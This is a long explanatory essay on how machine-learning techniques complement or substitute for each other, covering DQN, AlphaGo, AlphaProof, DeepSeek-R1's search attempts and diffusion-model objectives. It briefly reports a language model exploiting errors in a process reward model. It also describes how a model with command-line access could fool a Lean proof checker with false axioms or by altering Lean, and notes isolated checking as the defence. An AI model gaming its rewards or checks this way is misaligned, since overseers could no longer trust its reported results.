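1. The agent takes either the action with the highest estimated value or a random one. The share of random actions falls from 100 to 10 percent over the first million frames.
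2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory, which holds the latest million experiences.
3. It draws 32 experiences at random from this memory and computes their targets with the target network, an older copy of the main network.
4. It adjusts the main network to bring its estimates closer to those targets.
5. Every 10,000 updates, a figure that Tan and Brunskill (2018) give in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning*, it copies the main network's parameters into the target network.

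Long-Ji Lin published experience replay in 1992. Drawing stored experiences at random breaks up runs of similar screens and mixes data from many past versions of the agent, and each experience can be used for several updates. But as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, learning from old behaviour makes training more off-policy, which is one part of the triad. The first version of DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), used replay, and the 2015 version added the target network.

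The target network keeps the targets fixed between copies, so each stretch of training becomes an ordinary prediction problem. This slows the feedback without removing it. In the two-state example, w approaches 1.98 times its old value, the agent copies the new value into the target network, and the next target is higher.

Theory only partly supports target networks. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) shows that a target network prevents divergence in Leemon Baird's famous 1995 example, but that in general the agent must also cap its estimates. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove convergence for linear functions when the target network changes slowly and training penalises large parameters. In experiments with a table of values, *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) reports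 that learning sometimes failed entirely when the intervals between target updates were short, and was slow but successful when they were long.

### The factorial test

Mnih and colleagues trained their agent with each technique switched on or off, and Parr's slides reproduce the scores. The last two columns give the joint score expected on each scale if the two techniques are independent.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Additive forecast | Ratio forecast |
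|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 248 | 803 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 944 | 4,069 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 5,518 | 8,099 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 1,550 | 2,991 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 897 | 1,020 |

Replay and a target network are complements in all five games when their effect is measured in points, since each adds more points when the other is present. In Breakout, a target network adds 7 points without replay and 76 with it. In Seaquest, it adds 727 points without replay and 2,071 with it. When the effect is measured as a ratio, the two techniques are substitutes in every game except Space Invaders, since each multiplies the score by less when the other is present, though the difference is slight in Seaquest and River Raid.

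Ratios are hard to defend here because they depend on where the scale starts. Random play earns points in many games, and Mnih and colleagues subtract its score when they compare agents with people. Subtracting the same number from all four scores changes the ratio interaction but not the additive one. For example, subtracting 1,000 points from each River Raid score would lower the ratio interaction from 0.92 to 0.50.

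The additive scale has its own weakness, since points are not proportional to skill. In Breakout, an agent that learns to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall suddenly earns far more. Two techniques that each make an agent slightly more competent could look like complements because of how the game awards points.

The runs were also short, at 10 million frames instead of the 50 million in the main experiments. Mnih and colleagues evaluated each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score, so a lucky evaluation could raise the result. But they tried three learning rates for every combination, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the failures. The other settings came from an informal search, presumably with the complete system. These weaknesses don't explain the difference between scores of 3 and 317 in Breakout, but the small interaction in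 Space Invaders could easily be noise.

### A linear network as a control

A further control replaced the deep network with a single linear layer and kept both replay and the target network. Brunskill's slides give the scores:

| Game | Linear, both techniques | Deep, neither technique | Deep, both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 7,447 |
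| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 1,089 |

Brunskill remarks that using a deep network alone sometimes hurt performance. However, the networks in the first two columns differ in more than depth, because the linear one had both stabilising techniques and the deep one had neither.

The missing run is a linear network with neither replay nor a target network. Scores in these games cannot fall below zero, and in every game the last column exceeds the sum of the other two, so the additive interaction between the deep network and the pair of techniques is positive whatever the missing score is. If the missing Breakout score is also about 3, the deep network and the pair are strict complements in that game. They depend on each other much more strongly than replay and the target network do.

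### Multi-step returns and Rainbow

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 versions of DQN on 57 games, all with replay. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Without a target network or any other correction, value estimates passed that limit in 61 percent of runs. They often rose above a million before returning to plausible levels, but they never became infinite. Target networks made such errors much rarer, and agents with unrealistic estimates generally played worse.

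Multi-step returns also helped. The agent adds up the rewards of the next n steps before it uses its own estimate, so it relies less on bootstrapping. Without a target network, going from one step to ten cut the share of runs with impossible estimates from 94 to 21 percent. The best-scoring version used ten steps, uniform replay and no target network. Those runs lasted only about 20 million frames, but they suggest that longer returns can provide much of the benefit of a target network.

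In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six extensions of DQN and got the best results at the time on the Atari benchmark. When they removed each extension in turn, performance fell most without multi-step returns or prioritised replay, which repeats surprising experiences more often.

Removing double Q-learning from Rainbow made little difference to the median score. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it, which corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Hessel and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already limited overestimation by predicting a distribution of returns within a fixed range. If so, the two techniques are partial substitutes, and the leave-one-out test understates what double Q-learning can do.

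### Q-learning without replay or a target network

Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation can stabilise Q-learning without either technique. Consider a small change to the parameters, and write a for its effect on the value of the current state and b for its effect on the value of the next one. Off-policy training is stable if

γab − a²

is negative on average for every possible change. In the two-state example, a is 1 and b is 2, so the expression is 0.98 and w diverges.

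The expression cannot exceed γ²b²/4 for any a. In an ordinary network b has no limit, but layer normalisation bounds the size of the last hidden layer's output, and therefore the relevant part of b, whatever data the agent learns from. A penalty on large parameters in the final layer then cancels the rest. The network's nonlinearity is a separate source of instability, which shrinks as the normalised layer gets wider.

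The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a sufficiently wide layer and data from a fixed distribution. It guarantees that the estimates converge, but they may converge to wrong values. The Atari agent doesn't meet these conditions, because its behaviour, and therefore its data, changes as it learns, and its network uses ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. In Baird's example, which fits the theory more closely, layer normalisation removed most of the instability. The penalty made little difference alone, but adding a small amount of it to layer normalisation removed the rest.

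The PQN agent plays many copies of a game in parallel, trains on the latest experiences from all of them, and then discards the data. The copies are at different points in the game, so their screens are less alike than consecutive screens from one game. PQN also uses a form of multi-step return.

PQN took 100 million more frames than Rainbow to reach the same median score on 57 Atari games, but reached it about 50 times faster. Removing layer normalisation or using one-step targets made it much worse. Adding a replay memory of a million experiences did not change its final performance and made training six times slower. Replay was therefore redundant once parallel games supplied varied data. Gallici and colleagues found that running more games in parallel helped, but *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports no significant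 gain in PQN's scores from adding more.

### Batch normalisation and learning from a stream

Gallici and colleagues recommended layer normalisation partly because batch normalisation made PQN worse on Atari when they used it throughout the network. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced the failure to using running averages from earlier batches, instead of the current batch's statistics, when choosing actions and computing targets. These averages go out of date as the agent's parameters and behaviour change.

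The result reversed when batch normalisation used the current batch's statistics throughout. On 26 games, PQN reached a final score of 4.59 with batch normalisation and 4.14 with layer normalisation, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. With a different loss function, both scored about 4.67.

The same change made batch normalisation useful in C51, a relative of DQN that keeps replay and a target network. It raised the final score of C51 with batch normalisation from 72 to 147 percent of the score without normalisation. Palenicek and colleagues then increased the number of updates the agent made from stored experiences at each step. Ordinary C51 improved up to two updates per step and got worse beyond four. A version with batch normalisation, fixed-size weights and a falling learning rate kept improving up to eight, where its average score during training was 11.5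 times that of standard C51. Normalisation can thus make heavier replay worthwhile, even though it can make replay unnecessary in another system.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) also removed parallel games. Their agents learn from each experience once, as it arrives, and then discard it. Under this restriction, both DQN and classical Q-learning with a neural network stayed close to random play across 58 Atari games, even with the best of 30 settings for each game. DQN recovered with a large enough replay memory.

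Their alternative, Stream-Q, rescales observations and rewards, uses layer normalisation with sparse initial connections, and limits how much one update can change any parameter. It learned effectively without stored experiences, using the same settings for every game, and even learned Pong on a microcontroller. However, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes learning four-legged walking and object manipulation from scratch in this way as inefficient, so its robots first train on batches of data from parallel simulations.

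## Tree search and neural networks in Go

Go programs first beat a professional when Google DeepMind combined tree search with neural networks. Each method could already play at amateur level alone, so they are not strict complements, and how much combining them helps depends heavily on the scale. The same pairing has since worked well in formal proof, but an attempt to train a language model this way on ordinary text failed.

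### What each part could do before 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

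Monte Carlo tree search doesn't need an evaluation function. The program finishes the game from the current position with quick, partly random moves and records who won. It repeats these playouts thousands of times, stores their early moves in a tree, and steers later playouts towards moves that have won more often. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that averaging playouts without a tree had produced only weak amateur play. The best tree-search programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, also used move preferences learned from expert games, and reached 6 dan, a strong amateur grade.

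Other researchers trained neural networks to predict an expert's next move. The best earlier network predicted 44.4 percent of moves correctly. When such networks simply played the move to which they gave the highest probability, they won about 11 percent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source search program.

### AlphaGo's search loop

DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, has three learned parts:

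- **The policy network** gives each legal move a probability. It trained on about 30 million positions from human games and predicts 57 percent of expert moves.
- **The value network** estimates who will win from a position, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- **The playout policy** chooses moves from small patterns of stones. It predicts only 24 percent of expert moves but takes 2 microseconds per move, against 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

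The value network's training examples were at first too similar, a problem much like the one that replay addresses in Q-learning. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so a network trained on whole games memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then had an improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

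During a game, AlphaGo repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, it follows the moves with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. **Expand.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it can add a new position, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves from there.
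3. **Evaluate.** It obtains the value network's estimate v and the result z of one playout, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ at 0.5. If v is 0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, V is −0.4.
4. **Back up.** It adds V to the running average of every move on the path.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The policy network limits how many moves the search considers, and the value network lets it evaluate a position without exploring every continuation. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players but can be wrong about a position, while a playout gives an exact result for a game between weak players. Averaging the two helps when their errors differ.

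### Ratings with and without each part

Silver and colleagues compared versions of AlphaGo using Elo ratings, which convert a rating gap d into an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 230 points higher than its opponent wins 79 percent of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91 percent. Every version had five seconds per move on one machine. Versions without the policy network took their move probabilities from a simpler formula based on stone patterns.

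| How the search evaluates positions | Without policy network | With policy network |
|---|---|---|
| No search | not reported | 1,517 |
| Playouts | 1,457 | 2,416 |
| Value network | 1,655 | 2,177 |
| Both | 2,077 | 2,890 |

The version with playouts alone is the closest to an older Go program, so it is a natural baseline. Adding the policy network alone raises its rating by 959 Elo points, and adding the value network alone raises it by 620. Adding both raises it by 1,433, which is 146 points less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two networks are slight substitutes on the Elo scale.

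When the value network is present, playouts add 422 points without the policy network and 713 with it, so playouts and the policy network are complements. The policy network without search can serve as the baseline for comparing the value network and playouts, since a search with no evaluations would simply favour the moves that the network rates most likely. Adding the value network to this baseline gains 660 points, adding playouts gains 899, and adding both gains 1,373. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two are partial substitutes, as expected of two ways to judge a position.

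These interactions are small compared with the errors in the ratings. The policy network without search won 48 percent of its games against the search that used the value network and playouts but no policy network, although its rating was 560 points lower, which predicts a win rate of 4 percent. The two networks also shared eight graphics processors in the full version, while a version with only one network used all eight for it.

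The choice of scale makes a much larger difference. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908. The Elo formula gives the playouts-only version a 0.02 percent chance of beating him. Adding the value network raises this to 0.8 percent, adding the policy network to 5.6 percent, and adding both to 47 percent. If the two gains in win rate added, the full version would win about 6 percent of games. The networks are strong complements when measured by wins against a professional, although they are slight substitutes in Elo points. In October 2015 a version running on many machines, rated 3,140, beat Fan Hui five games to none.

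The policy network alone has a rating of 1,517, playout search alone has 1,457, and together they reach 2,416. Search itself and the policy network are therefore complements in Elo points if the pattern formula, choosing moves without search, would rate above 558. Silver and colleagues did not report that run. GnuGo, a program that predates Monte Carlo tree search, had a rating of 431, so the missing rating could be above or below 558.

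A network that played better on its own could perform worse inside the search. Silver and colleagues improved the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the improved network won more than 80 percent of games against the original. Yet the original, which imitated human players, worked better inside AlphaGo, presumably because people choose a varied set of promising moves while the improved network concentrated on a single best one. Slower networks could also weaken the search. A wider network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board beat the standard policy network in 69 percent of games without search. With search, it won only 5 percent, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

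### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used search during training as well as during play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games and the playouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one residual network. They started the network with random parameters and gave the system only the rules of Go.

In every position of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a set of improved move probabilities, π, and the program chooses its move from these. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z. Training then adjusts the network's own probabilities p and value estimate v to lower the loss

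(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is low when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is low when its probabilities match those from the search.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, because it looks at what follows each move. Training teaches the network to predict those better moves without searching. The next search starts from better probabilities and more accurate evaluations, so it finds even better moves. Training on the results of games played to the end also corrects errors in the network's value estimates, which would otherwise distort both the search and what the network learns from it.

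After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, though a rating difference this large is an extrapolation.

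The raw network learned from moves that search produced, so its rating does not show what a network could achieve without search. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. They found that replacing AlphaGo's plain layers with residual ones added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging its two networks added about 600 more.

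### DeepSeek's attempt with language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It already resembles a policy network because it gives each possible next token a probability, so several groups tried adding a value model and tree search.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes such an attempt among its unsuccessful experiments. The company prompted its model to divide each answer into marked reasoning steps, and searched over these steps with a value model trained beforehand. It then trained both models on the answers the search had found and repeated the process, as AlphaGo Zero does. The report gives two reasons for the failure:

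- The number of possible texts grows far faster than the number of possible continuations in a board game. DeepSeek limited how far each point in the tree could expand, but the search could then get stuck on a poor line of reasoning.
- The value model guides every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge partial answers accurately. Without a better value model, the search could not keep producing better training data.

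DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps during training. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether one was correct. The language model also learned to exploit errors in the scores. The method that succeeded, reinforcement learning with automatic checks of final answers, used neither tree search nor a process reward model.

The report gives no scores for these attempts and says that the ideas may still work. It concludes that tree search can improve answers when a value model is already available, but that using search to improve the models repeatedly remains unsolved. It does not conclude that search and language models fail in combination.

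### Search with a proof checker

Formal proof gives a language model something closer to the rules of Go. Mathematicians write statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several independent versions of the kernel exist, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. In November 2026, Lean confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was about 17 million lines long. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

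In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to Lean. Their system, AlphaProof, uses a 3-billion-parameter language model. Given a proof's current goals, the model suggests tactics (short commands that advance the proof) and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Lean runs each tactic, rejects invalid ones and returns the remaining goals. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search must prove them all.

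Board games always start from the same position, but a proof system needs many different problems to practise on. Hubert and colleagues used another language model to translate about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements. Even bad translations were usable for practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

Search and training then improved each other much as in Go. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with only 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. More search also helped the finished system:

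| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 chip-days, with further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. For the result in the last row, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem before attempting it. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three problems, and with a separate geometry system it reached a silver-medal score.

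AlphaProof succeeded where DeepSeek failed partly because Lean checks every step and shows exactly what remains to be proved. The number of possible moves does not fully explain the difference, since tactics are also text, with no fixed list to choose from. AlphaProof handles this by sampling a few suggestions and drawing more at important points. DeepSeek could compare final answers in mathematics with known solutions and run tests on code, but a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and its search had no reliable way to check intermediate steps. Lean does not show whether a valid step is useful, so AlphaProof still needs value estimates, but these have a definite meaning and AlphaProof can learn them from Lean-verified proofs.

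The amount of computation may also have mattered. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days. DeepSeek's successful training of R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, took about 4,200 chip-days on different chips, and its early experiments with search probably took less.

### Simpler loops in 2026

Some of AlphaProof's successors kept tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with informal reasoning and performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a language model replaces the value function. It evaluates partial proofs and proposes a strategy, which a second model tries to carry out.

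Other evidence suggests that stronger language models need less elaborate search. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, which solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A general language model writes proofs in Lean and revises them using the error messages. The system can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and run an evolutionary search that ranks unfinished proofs and develops the promising ones.

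They compared all four combinations of with and without these two additions. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the language model with only Lean's error messages also proved all nine, though at higher cost on the hardest. This comparison favours the full system because it covers only problems that system had already solved, so it cannot show whether the simple version would have solved any of the other 344.

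*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models in a simple loop on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Each model had a command line, a text editor, Lean and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30 percent, whereas AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44, or 9 percent, at a similar cost per success. Giving the models helper agents and a persistent memory made no difference on a sample of 100.

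A model with access to the command line could in principle defeat the checker by altering Lean, redefining a term so that a conjecture became trivial, or adding a false axiom. Adamczewski therefore compiled and checked each proof on separate, isolated systems. A second checker later rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and accepted two that the first had missed, which lowered the total from 147 to 144.

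Adamczewski sees the result as support for giving models simple tools instead of a prescribed search procedure. However, Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison changed both the language model and the search method. Separating their effects would require running the older model in the simple loop and the newer one in the evolutionary search, on the same 492 conjectures.

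## Diffusion models and the choice of what to predict

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The method dates from 2015 but remained marginal until 2020, when researchers at Berkeley changed both what the network predicts and the loss used to train it. In their test, the first change alone made no difference and the second alone made training unstable, but together they cut the error score of the generated images by three quarters. The same combination fails badly with a different network and larger images.

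### Learning to reverse noise

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from statistical physics. Its forward process repeatedly adds a little random noise to a training image until only noise remains. A network learns to undo these steps one at a time. If each step is small enough, undoing it means drawing from a normal distribution, so the network only has to supply a mean and a variance. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the learned reverse step up to a thousand times.

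Write x_0 for the original image and x_t for its version after t steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance b_t. The steps combine into a single formula:

x_t = √a_t x_0 + √(1 − a_t) ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each pixel value, and a_t is the product of 1 − b over all steps up to t. With the settings that became standard in 2020, b rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At step 300, the formula multiplies the image by 0.63 and the noise by 0.78. At step 1,000, it multiplies the image by only 0.006. Because the formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, training doesn't have to simulate the earlier steps.

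Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, photographs of bark and artificial pictures of overlapping discs. They mainly reported likelihoods, which measure the probability a model assigns to images it has not seen, and their likelihood on the discs was the best result yet reported. But five years later, the Berkeley group knew of no demonstration that a diffusion model could generate high-quality images.

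### The 2020 ablation

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, examined two choices. One is what the network should output. The mean of the reverse step depends on the noise in the current image:

mean = (x_t − ε b_t / √(1 − a_t)) / √(1 − b_t)

The network can output this mean directly, which is the obvious choice, or estimate ε and leave the rest to the formula.

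The other choice is the loss. The standard way to fit such a model is to lower the full variational bound, an upper limit on how improbable the model makes the training images. For each step, the bound has a term equal to the squared error in the mean divided by twice the variance of the reverse step. The plain loss drops these divisors and uses the squared error in whatever the network predicts, with the same weight at every step.

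Jonathan Ho and colleagues scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A trained classifier turns 50,000 generated images and a set of real ones into lists of numbers, and the FID compares the average and spread of the two sets of lists. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10 the scores were:

| Network predicts | Full bound | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the reverse step | 13.22 | unstable |
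| Noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

The baseline is mean prediction with the full bound. Predicting noise instead gave no gain, and switching to the plain loss while still predicting the mean produced images too poor to score. Testing each change alone would therefore have ruled out both. Without the missing score, nobody can calculate the size of the interaction, but its direction is clear on any scale.

Ho and colleagues trained each model once and reported its best FID during training, so the difference between 13.22 and 13.51 means little. A more serious weakness is that they chose most settings to improve CIFAR-10 image quality, presumably with the winning combination, and never varied the learning rate on that dataset. For larger images, they cut the learning rate to a tenth because training seemed unstable. A similar cut might have made mean prediction work with the plain loss.

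The result also depends on the measure. The plain loss is slightly worse by likelihood, the measure that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had emphasised. With noise prediction, a model trained on the full bound needs at most 3.70 bits to encode each colour value of a test image, and one trained on the plain loss needs at most 3.75, so a researcher who looked only at likelihoods would have kept the full bound.

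### Why the plain loss works with noise prediction

The full bound gives most weight to noise that nobody can see. If the reverse step has variance b_t, the squared error in ε at step t has the weight

b_t / (2 (1 − b_t)(1 − a_t))

With Ho and colleagues' settings, this weight is 0.27 at step 2 and 0.005 at step 300, more than 50 times smaller. At step 2, the noise typically changes a pixel by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. At step 300, it obscures much of the picture, and the network has to infer what the picture shows. The plain loss weights both steps equally, so training focuses more on the harder task. This also explains the slightly worse likelihoods, since more than half of the bits in Ho and colleagues' best model describe imperceptible detail.

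The unequal weights also make the full bound hard to optimise, which *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports as surprising. The bound's terms differ so much in size that picking steps uniformly at random gives a very noisy gradient. Choosing the steps by importance sampling, which accounts for these differences, reduced the noise and produced the best likelihoods in that paper.

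Reweighting explains why the plain loss beats the bound when the network predicts noise, but not why it fails when the network predicts the mean. Ho and colleagues offer no reason for the failure. One plausible cause is that the mean is almost identical to the input. At step 300, the noise term in the formula changes a typical pixel by about one brightness level, so the network has to copy its input almost perfectly. An error of one level would cancel the whole correction, yet it adds only about 0.00006 to the plain loss. The full bound multiplies the same error by about 80. When the network predicts noise, it doesn't have to copy x_t, because the formula supplies it directly, much as a shortcut connection would.

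The two choices in the table also overlap. Plain squared error on the mean weights the steps differently from plain squared error on the noise, so moving down the right-hand column changes the weighting as well as the target. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a general version for the clean image, the noise and the velocity (a weighted difference between the first two). For a fixed network output, measuring the error in one of these quantities instead of another is exactly equivalent to reweighting the noise levels. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023) likewise shows that the noise and velocity losses can be written as weighted versions of the variational bound.

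In *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*, Salimans and Ho (2022) tested the effect of the prediction target separately from that of the loss weighting on CIFAR-10. With the weighting implied by Ho and colleagues' plain loss, they got an FID of 2.59 from predicting noise and 2.65 from predicting either the clean image or velocity. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are within the remaining uncertainty, which Salimans and Ho put at about 0.1. On small images, much of the benefit of predicting noise in 2020 may therefore have come from the weighting it gave to a plain squared error. Salimans and Ho did not test mean prediction, so the most puzzling entry in the 2020 table remains unexplained.

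The target still mattered with one other weighting that Salimans and Ho tried, which never lets the weight on the clean-image error fall below 1, even when the input is almost pure noise. Predicting the clean image or velocity worked well, scoring 2.53 and 2.45, but training diverged when the network predicted noise. Recovering the image from a noise estimate requires dividing by √a_t, which is close to zero for such inputs, so small errors become huge. That can't be the full explanation, because noise prediction has the same problem with the velocity weighting, yet it scored 2.56.

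### What else changed between 2015 and 2020

Both halves of the winning pair were already present in a related method. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, trained a network by score matching. The score is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image would most increase its probability. For noise of size σ, the training target is −ε/σ, so estimating the score amounts to estimating the noise. Song and Ermon multiplied the squared error at each noise level by σ² to keep the levels at a similar magnitude. If s is the network's estimate, this gives

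σ² (s + ε/σ)² = (σs + ε)²

which is the plain squared error in the noise, apart from a constant factor. Ho and colleagues showed that the same objective, with different weights, is the variational bound of a diffusion model.

Song and Ermon's FID on CIFAR-10 was 25.32, so the pair alone was not enough. Ho and colleagues' baseline, which used neither half of it, scored 13.22. They list several other differences that they believe improved their images:

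- **The network.** They used a U-Net, which processes an image at progressively coarser resolutions and then works back to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. They added attention layers. Song and Ermon's network also borrowed from the U-Net, but used a different design.
- **The scale of the input.** Shrinking the image at each step keeps the network's inputs at a similar size, whereas Song and Ermon's noisy images grew in variance.
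- **The end of the forward process.** It removes almost all trace of the image, so the pure noise that starts generation closely matches what the network saw in training.
- **The step sizes.** They follow from the forward process, while Song and Ermon set them by hand.

Ho and colleagues did not test these changes separately, and they did not run the new objective on the 2015 network, a much simpler convolutional design. Their run closest to the 2015 method used the 2020 network to predict both the mean and the variance under the full bound, and it scored 23.69. That is about level with Song and Ermon and not far behind the 21.7 of SNGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A better network might therefore have made diffusion respectable without the new objective, but the available tests can't show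 how much of the five-year delay was due to the objective, the network, computing power or lack of interest.

Song and Ermon had dismissed the 2015 method as "not very scalable", partly because they thought training had to simulate thousands of steps for each image. The formula for x_t makes that unnecessary. Progress was quick once the images were good. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) appeared less than a year after Ho and colleagues' work, and describes that work and Song and Ermon's as the breakthrough.

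### When noise prediction fails

Predicting noise or velocity became the usual choice, but researchers increasingly changed the rest of the system to accommodate it. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) finds only one publicly available model, from 2021, that predicts noise directly in the pixels of 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs. Later systems generated small images first, switched targets, or worked in a latent space, where another network represents the image in compressed form. The compressed image typically has 4,096 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the photograph.

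Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, returned to working on pixels, using a plain transformer. The model cuts a 256 × 256 photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so with three colours each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The transformer's internal representation of a patch also has 768 numbers. Li and He compared this with 64 × 64 photographs cut into 4 × 4 patches of 48 numbers each, which kept the number of patches and the width of the network the same.

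They mixed a clean image x with noise ε in varying proportions and defined velocity as x − ε. Anyone who knows the mixture, its proportions and one of the three quantities can calculate the other two, so the network can predict any of them while the loss measures the error in any other. Li and He trained all nine combinations at both sizes. The ranges below give the FID across the three losses:

| Network predicts | 768 numbers per patch | 48 numbers per patch |
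|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8.62–10.45 | 3.55–5.76 |
| Velocity | 96.53–126.88 | 3.46–6.12 |
| Noise | 372.38–394.58 | 3.63–6.20 |

With small patches, every combination works, and the choice of loss matters more than the choice of target. With large patches, only clean-image prediction works, and it works with every loss. Noise prediction with squared error on the noise, the pair that performed best in 2020, has an FID of 4.02 with small patches and 394.58 with large ones, the worst of all nine combinations. With the velocity loss, switching from noise to clean-image prediction lowers the FID by 0.08 with small patches and by 364 with large ones.

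Li and He attribute this to how much information the network has to carry. Noise varies independently in all 768 numbers, so a network predicting it must preserve all of them through every layer. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are related, so clean patches vary mainly along far fewer directions, and the network can discard the rest. As evidence, they passed each patch through a narrow layer before the transformer. Clean-image prediction still worked when that layer was only 16 numbers wide, and widths from 32 to 512 improved the FID by up to 1.3.

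The two columns of the table differ in image size as well as patch size, but Li and He ran a simpler experiment that varied only the dimension. They embedded two-dimensional data in spaces of 2 to 512 dimensions and trained a small network with 256 units per layer. Noise and velocity prediction worked poorly at 16 dimensions and failed at 512, while clean-image prediction continued to work. To check whether noise prediction just needed a different mix of noise levels in training, they tried four mixes on ImageNet, and its FID never fell below 355.

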